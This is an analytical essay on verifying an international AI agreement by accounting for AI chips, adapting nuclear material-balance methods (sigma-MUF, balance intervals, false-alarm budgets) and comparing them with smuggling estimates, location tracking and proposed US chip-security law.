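Better hardware has a smaller effect. The number of operations a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so together the two trends cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold each year. Smaller quantities of chips are also easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to identify most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents by their cooling equipment, unless someone deliberately conceals them, but a container with 100 H100-equivalents has no distinctive external features.

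These figures apply to a fixed level of capability. If governments mainly fear that a rival will overtake them, the quantity that matters depends on how much computing power everyone else is using, and can grow. An agreement that freezes the leading models makes the fear of being overtaken and the fear of a rival reaching a fixed capability more alike, because a diverter then only has to pass a fixed level to take the lead.

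*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause between two countries. Both keep adding chips for permitted uses, and their computing power doubles every six months. Research capacity doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. In the main example, one country is six months behind. If it secretly restarts development when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which has stayed paused. It needs 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two.

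For two equal countries, Gan considers a secret programme that must gain as much ground as 12 months of full-speed work would have gained at the start. With these growth rates, the time it needs after d months of pause works out as

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

This gives 12 months at the start of the pause, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two years, by which time research capacity has quadrupled. In the main example, an inspectorate that takes ten months to detect a secret programme would be in time at the start but too late a year later. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast real programmes, but any agreement that permanently fixed one conversion time would become less safe as the number of chips grew.

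### Where the comparison with plutonium breaks down

Plutonium stays usable in weapons for far longer than any agreement is likely to last, whereas chips lose value within years. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* puts the useful life of past generations in frontier training at roughly four years. Chips remain quite useful in the meantime. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and its 2024 upgrade, the H200. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged that a US rule would permit enough H200 exports to train models matching or exceeding the best American ones.

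Baker suggests using this ageing as a safeguard by storing unwanted chips until they are obsolete and then destroying them. That would work against a diverter who wants to overtake the frontier. It is less convincing if the danger lies at a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms would let the same chips reach that level in less time each year, and a hidden stock could become more dangerous as it aged.

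A late discovery can still be very valuable, because chips can't run without power. Suppose a state diverts 10,000 H100s to a prepared site for a training run of 10^25 operations, which starts on day 26 and would end on day 55. If inspectors find the site on day 40 and somebody cuts the power, the run stops about halfway through. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort at monitored sites, where an operator can switch off every chip from one point. At a secret site, a government would first have to find the chips and gain control of them.

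However, if the diverter has finished training a model, inspectors may recover all 10,000 chips and still leave the model in the diverter's hands. A trained model is a set of files, so its owner can copy it to another country, which is impossible with plutonium. If the diverter is only running a model, taking away the chips stops the work, at least until the diverter finds others.

An operator can misuse chips without moving them, which for material accountancy is their most serious difference from nuclear material. Making a bomb from stored plutonium means taking it out of the store, which leaves a gap that inspectors can find. An operator could switch a data centre from permitted work to a forbidden training run overnight, and every chip would still be in its rack at the next count. With no time spent moving or installing chips, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft agreement's 10^24 ceiling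 in about three days.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat hidden data centres and unaccounted-for use of known ones as separate problems. To detect misuse, inspectors would have to account for computing time as well as chips. A site with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10^24 operations takes about 29,000 of them, or 0.08%. If inspectors could measure the site's use only to within 1%, about twelve such runs a year would fall within the measurement error.

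An account of computing time, unlike a count of chips, would have a measurement error much like sigma-MUF at a reprocessing plant. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect this error to make power meters and similar sensors miss small deployments.

An operator could also disguise training as inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of training that uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference that uses 20%. Slowing the training to 20% might make it look like inference to somebody watching only the power meters. The run would take twice as long, so the three days would become six.

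## How small a loss could a weekly, monthly or yearly chip balance reveal?

A significant quantity could be as few as eight chips or nearly a million, depending on what an agreement forbids. Whether a chip balance can reveal a loss of that size depends on sigma-MUF, which depends on the mistakes people make when they record and count chips. Only some of those mistakes grow as the balance interval gets longer.

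### How the errors grow

Timing errors recur at every closing. Suppose a truck leaves an airport on Monday with 2,000 chips and reaches a data centre on Wednesday. If the cut-off falls on Tuesday, the stocktakers at both ends miss the chips, and the balance shows 2,000 unaccounted for. Late reports and different cut-off times between sites have a similar effect. Each balance, like a nuclear one, has two such errors, one from the opening stocktaking and one from the closing stocktaking, however short the interval.

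Recording mistakes build up as chips move. A clerk might type 80 as 8 or enter a delivery twice. If the mistakes are independent, their combined error grows with the square root of time, as it does for random measurement errors, so a year's error is typically about seven times a week's.

The total error from a steady bias grows in proportion to time. Suppose a company scraps 900 chips a month and reports 1,000. The book stock falls by 100 too many every month, and after a year somebody could have taken 1,200 chips without leaving a gap between the book stock and the physical stock. A factory could have a similar bias in its reported yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. If it reports a yield of 80% when the true figure is 81%, it makes 1.25% more working chips than it declares.

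If these errors are independent of one another, their variances add:

σ² = 2c² + r²Δ + (bΔ)²

Here σ is sigma-MUF and Δ is the balance interval in years. The closing error c is the standard deviation of the error in one stocktaking. The random flow error r is the standard deviation of a year's recording mistakes. The bias b is the typical size of a steady error, in chips per year. The actual bias is unknown, because accountants would correct for any bias they knew about.

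### What a serial-number count would remove

Inspectors could read the serial number of every chip and compare it with a register. This would give them a list of specific chips to look for, which is far more useful than a total. But this works better for some errors than for others.

| Error | Growth with the interval | Does a full serial-number count remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in transit at the cut-off | None, recurs at each closing | No, unless inspectors also count in trucks and warehouses |
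| Late reports and different cut-off times | None, recurs at each closing | Partly: a chip counted twice shows up at once, but a chip that nobody counted stays missing until it turns up |
| Independent recording mistakes | Square root of time | Mostly, once inspectors have traced each mismatched number |
| Bias in retirement figures | In proportion to time | Only if the "retired" chips are still at a site that inspectors visit |
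| Bias in factory yield figures | In proportion to time | No, because an unregistered chip has no number to look for |

The last row is the hardest case, because a chip that was never registered won't show up as missing, so somebody has to watch the factory. For chips with built-in verification hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, plus cameras and resident overseers wherever the hardware is made.

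A full serial-number count mainly reduces r in the formula. It does much less to reduce the part of c that comes from chips in transit, and c matters most when the interval is short.

### A worked example

The hypothetical country from earlier has a book stock of 650,000 chips and imports 200,000 a year. The error sizes below are illustrations, not estimates for any real country.

The closing error c is 1,000 chips, a little under two days of imports. The yearly variance of the recording mistakes, r², is 3,000,000. Three mistakes a year of 1,000 chips each would produce that variance, as would 300 mistakes of 100 chips each. The bias b is 1,000 chips a year, or 0.5% of imports.

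| Interval | Closing errors, 2c² | Recording mistakes, r²Δ | Bias, (bΔ)² | Sigma-MUF | Loss for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 2,000,000 | 57,700 | 400 | 1,430 | 4,700 |
| Month | 2,000,000 | 250,000 | 6,900 | 1,500 | 4,900 |
| Year | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,450 | 8,100 |

The last column applies the 3.3-sigma rule, with a 5% false-alarm probability for each test. Closing the balance weekly instead of yearly requires 51 extra counts a year but reduces the detectable loss only from 8,100 chips to 4,700. About 97% of the variance in a weekly balance comes from the two stocktakings, and a shorter interval does not reduce that variance. Even hourly closings could not bring the detectable loss below 3.29 × √2 × 1,000, or about 4,650 chips. At these error sizes, the stocktakings cause more than half the variance at any interval shorter than about seven months.

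If a serial-number count removed all the recording mistakes, the detectable loss would drop from 8,100 to 5,700 chips for the yearly balance but would hardly change for the weekly one.

The table also makes the weekly balance look more sensitive than it is. An inspector who accepts a 5% false-alarm probability every week will get two or three false alarms a year. If the probability of any false alarm is instead limited to 5% for the whole year, the threshold for each of the 52 tests rises from 1.645 to 3.09 sigma, and a sudden loss has to reach about 6,800 chips for a 95% chance of detection. With twelve monthly tests under the same yearly limit, the loss has to reach about 6,400 chips. Monthly balances in this country are therefore slightly more sensitive than weekly ones, even to a theft that happens all at once.

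The weekly tests are nearly useless for detecting a slow theft. If somebody takes 8,100 chips in equal amounts over the year, the weekly loss is about 156 chips, a ninth of the weekly sigma-MUF.

| Separate tests per year, sharing a 5% false-alarm budget | Chance of detecting 8,100 chips taken evenly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 12 | 16% |
| 52 | 7% |

Weekly testing detects this theft 7% of the time, but it would raise an alarm 5% of the time even if nothing were missing. Avenhaus and Frick's 1974 theorem predicts this pattern for separate tests. The calculation ignores the correlation between consecutive balances, which share a stocktaking.

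### When weekly closing stops being worthwhile

The result depends heavily on the closing error, c. The next table changes only c and keeps r and b the same. It gives the sudden loss that inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting if all the year's tests together are allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Closing error c | Weekly | Monthly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 6,600 |
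| 100 | 1,300 | 2,200 | 6,600 |
| 1,000 | 6,800 | 6,400 | 8,100 |
| 5,000 | 33,500 | 30,300 | 24,200 |
| 10,000 | 67,000 | 60,500 | 47,000 |

With a closing error, c, of 100 chips, weekly balances can reveal a sudden loss one-fifth the size of the smallest a yearly balance can reveal. Weekly balances lose their advantage over monthly ones when c reaches about 640 chips, and over yearly ones at about 1,340. Above that, weekly tests are less sensitive to every kind of loss. They still detect thefts sooner, but only very large ones. At c = 10,000, a theft would have to be a tenth of the country's chips to be detected.

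An inspectorate that wants short intervals therefore has to reduce c first. The 965 H100s mentioned above could reach the 10^24 ceiling in 30 days. To have a 95% chance of noticing that many missing, inspectors would need a closing error below about 200 chips, even if they accepted a 5% false-alarm probability at every closing. For the 9,600 H100s that could perform 10^25 operations in the same time, the limit is about 2,000. A country with 650,000 chips might be able to count them that accurately if it could freeze shipments for a day or get good records from carriers, but the available figures for the world as a whole are much worse.

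### The world's chips on paper

Nobody has closed a balance for all the world's AI chips. The closest public equivalent is *AI Chip Owners*, in which the research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips that the main designers have sold since 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these chips too, leaving about a million. They use that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

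The figures are labelled as chips but are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Its sales estimates also include about 1.5 million H20s, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China. That is already more than the 1.12 million for all Chinese customers.

Untraced chips aren't necessarily missing. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the untraced group includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories. They own their chips openly, but analysts don't have a breakdown.

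In accounting terms, the 20.2 million is a book stock that nobody has compared with a physical count. Epoch AI works mostly from chip designers' revenue and estimated prices. It has identified facilities that hold about 15% of the total, or 3 million H100-equivalents, though it looked only for large ones. Who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, since an American company may keep its chips in Malaysia.

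The count contains every kind of error in the formula. One recording mistake inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a correction on 15 April 2026, after the researchers found they had not properly subtracted the chips of Oracle, a cloud company, from the "Other" owners. The error was as large as the entire remainder in which Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden cluster could fit.

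The model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* may be biased. It estimates that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive gave a figure of 3 million. If the model assumes prices that are too high, it will undercount every quarter and the gap will keep growing. But it overestimated shipments of the earlier Hopper generation, at 4.3 million compared with Nvidia's 4 million. Its total for both generations was only about 2% low, so part of the problem may be that it assigned revenue to the wrong chip.

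Closing errors come from the company accounts. Chip designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The final owner gets the chips later and may need weeks or months to install them. Epoch AI noted in 2026 that Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Nvidia's financial quarters also end about a month after calendar quarters do, so each quarter's sales have to be split between two calendar quarters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* splits them by assuming that sales run at a constant rate, which is slightly wrong whenever sales are growing. It also leaves out retired chips. That makes little difference to the total while it is growing this fast, but a real balance would have to include them.

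Epoch AI's 90% interval for Nvidia B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025 runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips. The width of a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations, which is also the loss needed for 95% detection. So if this estimate were the book stock and inspectors counted every B300 perfectly, about 177,000 chips from that quarter's sales would have to be missing for them to have a 95% chance of noticing. Inspectors with access to factory records would do far better than outsiders who divide revenue by price. The gap is even wider for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) places about 1.3 million at two large sites and infers from indirect evidence that the total is between 2 and 3 million.

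### How many chips ship in a day?

Better records would reduce the recording mistakes and the bias, but the cut-off problem would remain, and it is severe at global scale. Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 add up to sales of about 2.7 million chips, or 3.9 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 29,000 chips, or 42,000 H100-equivalents, a day.

Shipments have grown since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That is half the computing power the whole industry sold in the same quarter a year earlier. Total new computing power per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold each year since 2024. If that trend held, daily sales by the third quarter of 2026 were around 106,000 H100-equivalents. A one-day error in the cut-off for a worldwide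 balance would then be about the size of xAI's original Colossus cluster.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents equals less than six hours of world shipments at the 2025 rate, and a little over two hours at the estimated 2026 rate. The 965 H100s in the earlier example equal about half an hour of shipments at the 2025 rate. If an inspectorate could close the world balance with a typical error of one day's shipments at each end and no other errors, a loss would have to reach nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents at the 2025 rate to have a 95% chance of detection. At the 2026 rate, it would have to reach almost 500,000.

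Some of this error would cancel if it were the same each time. If every count missed the last day's deliveries, the opening and closing stocks would both be a day short. But shipments are growing so fast that many more chips are delivered per day in 2026 than in 2025, so a yearly balance would show a loss of about 64,000 H100-equivalents even if no chips were missing.

Chips waiting for installation make the problem worse. If the average chip takes four weeks to get from the designer's sale to a working rack, then at the 2025 rate about 1.2 million H100-equivalents are sold but not yet running at any moment. Inspectors could count them using figures from assemblers and carriers, but a 10% error in those figures would be 120,000 H100-equivalents, three times the one-day error.

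### Counting one site at a time

A site balance avoids most of this, because its errors depend on traffic at that site rather than across the whole industry. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips, and few arrive or leave in a normal week. If someone removed 10,000 of them, one rack in five would be empty, and the loss would be noticeable without a cut-off rule.

Inspectors could find a smaller loss without reading every serial number. If 1,000 chips were missing, checking about 150 randomly chosen positions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, by the formula the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium. Aarne and Petrie do a similar calculation for chips that somebody has tampered with at the factory. If a batch contains 1,000 tampered-with chips and inspectors test one in every thousand chips in the batch, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

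Testing many sites separately brings back the problem of false alarms in a milder form. If 1,000 sites each have a weekly balance and a closing error of 20 chips, there are 52,000 tests a year. Sharing a 5% false-alarm budget among them raises each threshold to about 4.8 sigma, but the detectable loss at one site is still only about 180 chips. The exact figure assumes the errors follow a bell curve even very far from the centre, which is doubtful. At a real site, the rare large errors would more likely come from somebody forgetting to report a whole delivery.

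A diverter could respond by taking 20 chips from every site in the same week. The loss would total 20,000 chips, but the separate site tests would have only about a 3% chance of detecting it. If inspectors add the 1,000 site figures together, the total has a standard deviation of about 900 chips, so a loss of 20,000 would be obvious. The sum of many good site balances can therefore be much more accurate than a single worldwide balance, provided the sites don't all make the same mistake.

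Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Counts at their data centres would cover most of the chips but would not solve the problem of untraced owners.

A site balance covers only chips that have reached the site, so it misses a shipment diverted on its way from the factory. To catch that diversion, inspectors have to compare what the seller shipped with what the buyer's site received, as nuclear inspectors do when they check the shipper/receiver difference.

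### What smuggling cases show

The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, against US export rules, gives some idea of how much diversion goes unseen when nobody routinely makes this comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and corresponds to about 466,000 chips.

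The researchers estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. Court cases and news reports about chips that left legal supply chains gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Reports on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales gave 700,000. Both intervals are very wide, so the agreement between the estimates is less reassuring than it looks. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000, and nobody knows what share of the real total that is. The researchers assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, and based their central guess of 25% partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

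An earlier estimate from CNAS (2025) was about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000, but it uses part of the CNAS model, so it is only partly an independent check.

Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, about eleven days of world shipments at that year's third-quarter rate. A world balance with a one-day cut-off error might reveal a total of that size if its other errors were small, but it could not reveal the individual cases.

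The largest alleged gap at a single cloud company is at Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, values the company's imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment containing some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips is 37% of what the company imported, but less than two days of world shipments. A balance for the company would clearly show the gap, but a balance for the world could not distinguish it from cut-off error. Nobody has proved that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

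In another case, an inspector might have detected the alleged diversion without statistics, by visiting the buyer and comparing its purchases with its premises. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of helping to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. According to the indictment, that company could not have stored or used the quantities it ordered.

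Countries can make a similar comparison with customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If each recent Nvidia chip and its share of the server cost about $45,000, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 70,000 chips. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because customs officers in the two countries may classify the same goods differently or record them in different years.

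## Can continuous tracking replace periodic closing?

Comparing customs records or company accounts can show that chips are missing, but often long after they disappeared. If every chip regularly reported its location, inspectors might not have to wait for the next count. Nuclear inspectors have long used instruments in a similar way, to monitor the liquid in a plant's tanks around the clock. These proved very useful, but inspectors still needed the measured balance.

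### Watching the tanks

In solution monitoring, instruments continuously record the level and density of the liquid in each tank, not just at a cut-off. The IAEA first tried it at the small German plant at Karlsruhe, where inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson report that the readings helped several times to resolve a discrepancy or confirm what the operator had declared. The operator owned the instruments, and inspectors had no independent proof that the readings were genuine, but falsifying many charts consistently would have taken great effort.

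If the level in an idle tank stays flat for a week, inspectors know that nobody has simply drained solution from it. If a balance shows 2 kg of plutonium missing, they can search the records for a transfer that someone booked late or twice, instead of waiting to see whether the discrepancy disappears in the next balance. At Tokai, solution kept moving while inspectors verified the stock for the monthly cut-off, but they could track where it had gone from the level readings.

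Tokai's original instruments could not send data to a computer, so engineers had to add new ones to a working plant. Ehinger and Johnson call the readings from the main process tanks invaluable, although inspectors did much of the early analysis by looking at graphs and relying on experience.

The readings could not replace the measured balance because level and density give only a rough idea of how much plutonium a tank holds, so the operator still has to take samples. Inspectors also have to check the instruments, since a faulty dip tube gives a false level. The experts who advised on Rokkasho preferred instruments that belonged to the inspectorate. They accepted that a lack of money or space would sometimes force inspectors to use the operator's instruments, and that inspectors would then need a way to confirm that the data were genuine.

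### How short could the interval become?

*Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues, 2015) proposed using such instruments for the balance itself, so that an operator could close it daily or even hourly. At Rokkasho, tank readings already contribute to the monthly check, but the balance also depends on laboratory results. The plant's plutonium product tank has a five-day cycle, so a daily balance that used the laboratory result for that tank would be five days late, plus the time for the analysis. Cipiti and colleagues cite this delay as part of the reason a full interim check is unlikely to happen more than once every ten days.

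The faster balance would use level gauges and flowmeters, which can be accurate to 0.1% or better. An optical instrument would shine light through the solution and, within seconds, estimate its plutonium content to about 1–2%. The operator would rely on computer models for extraction columns and evaporators, and these models are unlikely to do better than 3–5%.

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres of solution containing 20 kg of plutonium. A level gauge accurate to 0.1% has an error of 1 litre, which contains 20 g of plutonium. If someone removes 25 litres, containing 500 g, the level falls by 25 times that error. If they replace the 25 litres with another liquid, the level stays the same and the concentration falls by 2.5%, at most two and a half times the error of the optical instrument. Frequent balances from process instruments therefore detect simple removals very well but substitution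 much less well. Cipiti and colleagues expect the slower, more accurate balances to catch substitution that continues over a long period.

The choice of interval then depends on false alarms. Cipiti and colleagues apply Page's test, the running sum that resets at zero, in this form:

Sᵢ = max(Sᵢ₋₁ + MUFᵢ − k, 0)

Here k is an allowance that the test subtracts at every closing, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. Both are set by running a simulated plant with no losses and adjusting them until the false-alarm probability is acceptable. Hourly balances mean 8,760 tests a year, so keeping the same yearly false-alarm probability requires a less sensitive test at each closing.

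If k is 5 g and h is 40 g, a loss of 10 g per balance adds a net 5 g each time and sets off the alarm after about eight balances, or about eight hours with hourly closings. A loss of 4 g per balance is below the allowance, so on average the sum does not grow, even though hourly losses of that size would total 35 kg over a year of continuous running. Cipiti and colleagues expect their method to outperform monthly and yearly balances against slow, simple removals, but they acknowledge that measurement error still limits it for very long diversions. They designed it for a country's own regulator, because international inspectors would find it hard to confirm that the data were genuine.

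### What can inspectors follow about a chip?

| Method | What it observes | How often | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Reports of sales, moves and retirements | At each transfer | Only that a record lists the chip at a place |
| Signal timing | A reply from a chip with power and a connection | As often as inspectors choose | The chip exists, works and is within a certain distance |
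| Cameras | Movement in a hall or warehouse | Continuously | Nobody has visibly removed equipment since the last count |
| Seals | Whether someone has opened a rack or crate | When someone checks the seal, or continuously if it is electronic | Chips that inspectors counted earlier are probably still inside |
| Usage reporting | Activity, temperature or power use | Continuously | A chip is running, but not necessarily where or for what |

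A register is the easiest form of continuous tracking to set up. A researcher at the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, has no reliable way of knowing where chips go after export. CNAS proposed that the bureau require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. Inspectors would then always have an up-to-date book stock, but it would be based on reports rather than physical checks. If a buyer reported 2,000 chips at a warehouse that never received them, the register would wrongly include those chips.

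Signal timing can test such an entry. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip has to sign the reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

distance ≤ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of the landmark and cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Detours and slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A slow reply therefore proves little about where the chip is, and even a fast one does not show which building it is in.

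*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and recommended combining it with a central register. Timing can then be used to check whether a chip could be at its registered location.

Cameras and seals only preserve the result of an earlier count. The experts who advised on Rokkasho recommended two forms of containment or surveillance for nuclear material that is difficult to measure again. That approach would suit chips in a warehouse but is less practical in a working data centre, because staff keep opening racks for repairs. If 5% of a site's 50,000 chips failed each year, staff would replace about seven a day.

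Usage reporting is the only one of these methods that addresses misuse of chips that never leave their racks. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on a chip's location, user and use. A chip can pass a location check every hour while someone uses it for a forbidden training run.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the available ways to verify a chip's location. It rated signal timing as more robust than inventory software, video inspections or other forms of geolocation, and recommended physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It judged the cost feasible but not trivial, and warned that the method's shortcomings had received too little attention.

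### Tools and laws in late 2026

Nvidia announced tracking software for its data-centre chips in December 2025, calling it "opt-in" in the headline. The software had no "kill switch" for disabling chips, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). By May 2026 Nvidia was offering the service, Fleet Intelligence, to customers for free, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the service also monitors the chips' condition, and that it uses server data and signal delay to judge whether they are at an authorised location.

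On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers could use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in a US government audit. Nvidia would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia's chief executive said it had shipped by October 2025, and a smaller share of everything it has sold since. Nvidia also announced that it would apply new US remote-access rules worldwide. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that these rules concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The rules address who uses the chips, which location checks can't establish.

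Congress may soon require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require security mechanisms for chips and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). By July 2026, lawmakers were moving it into the annual defence bill with two other export-control measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes this as the last approval the measures needed to join the defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

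The act may not bring continuous tracking even if it becomes law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable mechanism and signal timing as another, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee also allowed periodic certification by a US company that keeps secure control of the chips. The department could therefore satisfy the act with periodic counts, and it would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

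Rehman objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. Shao (2026) argues that the bill's language is ambiguous, that it lacks enforcement mechanisms, and that it could harm the US chip industry. In June 2026, Huizenga proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that the government first assess which mechanisms would work.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about Foster's account. Nvidia's own tool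 makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

Older chips are less likely to be covered. The committee's version applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip already running abroad would apparently be exempt until it was re-exported or transferred. Owners could in principle install tracking software on chips they already have, but Nvidia's announcement gives only a total for Fleet Intelligence, without a breakdown by chip generation. This gap matters because most of the largest known clusters still relied on Hopper chips at the end of 2025.

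### Would tracking end the wait?

Speed is the main argument for tracking, since a daily location check could reveal the silence of missing chips the next day.

But chips also stop responding for innocent reasons. Suppose 1% of the hypothetical country's 650,000 chips, or about 6,500, are switched off on any given day for repairs or lack of work. If each chip went offline independently, that number would have a standard deviation of only about 80, and another 965 unresponsive chips, enough to reach the 10^24 ceiling in 30 days, would stand out clearly. However, chips often go offline together. When a site with 5,000 chips loses its network connection, the number of unresponsive chips jumps by 5,000.

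Inspectors can look at each site separately and wait for connections to return, but waiting uses up some of the time that tracking saves. With daily checks, a seven-day grace period and three days to arrange a visit, they could take up to 11 days to confirm a loss. Somebody also has to act on the result. At THORP, staff had an abnormal accounting figure months before anyone found the leak.

Chips without power cannot respond, so signal timing does not reduce the closing error from chips in transit or awaiting installation. Separate trackers can help with chips in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed location devices in selected high-risk shipments. Tracking every shipment this way would be a much larger task, so inspectors would probably rely on seals and carriers'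 records for the rest.

Tracking also depends on equipment that the inspectorate does not control. Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers and comes from the company that sold the chips. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks and the servers that collect the replies. In an international agreement, each side would have to trust that third party and would also need some assurance about the chips' software and keys. China is unlikely to accept a system that only a US company or agency can inspect. Comparing the replies with power use, network traffic and delivery records would make falsification harder, just as 25 charts were harder to falsify than one.

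Companies and governments may not want to reveal where their chips are or how heavily they use them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the US bill, says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That reduces the risk of government surveillance but is too weak for a treaty, because the company or its government may be the one suspected of diverting chips. An inspectorate could instead receive only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a chip is within 500 km of its declared site. It would learn less about the owner's business but would find it harder to investigate a discrepancy.

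Tracking could still make each closing much less work. If 99% of the country's chips respond at the cut-off, inspectors can concentrate on finding the other 6,500. To detect 965 missing chips reliably, they need a closing error below about 200, so they would have to account for the chips that did not respond to within about 3%. They would also have to visit some of the chips that did respond, because timing cannot distinguish between nearby buildings. If 1% of those chips were not where the register listed them, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

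## What balance interval would a chip agreement need?

Even with tracking, an inspectorate has to decide how often to compare its register with the chips themselves. A theft just after a closing can stay hidden for the whole balance interval. Inspectors then need time to compare the figures, find out whether the gap has an innocent explanation, and get somebody to cut the power. All of this has to fit within the conversion time:

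balance interval + evaluation + resolving the alarm + response ≤ conversion time

Thomas Cochran applied much the same test to the nuclear timeliness goals.

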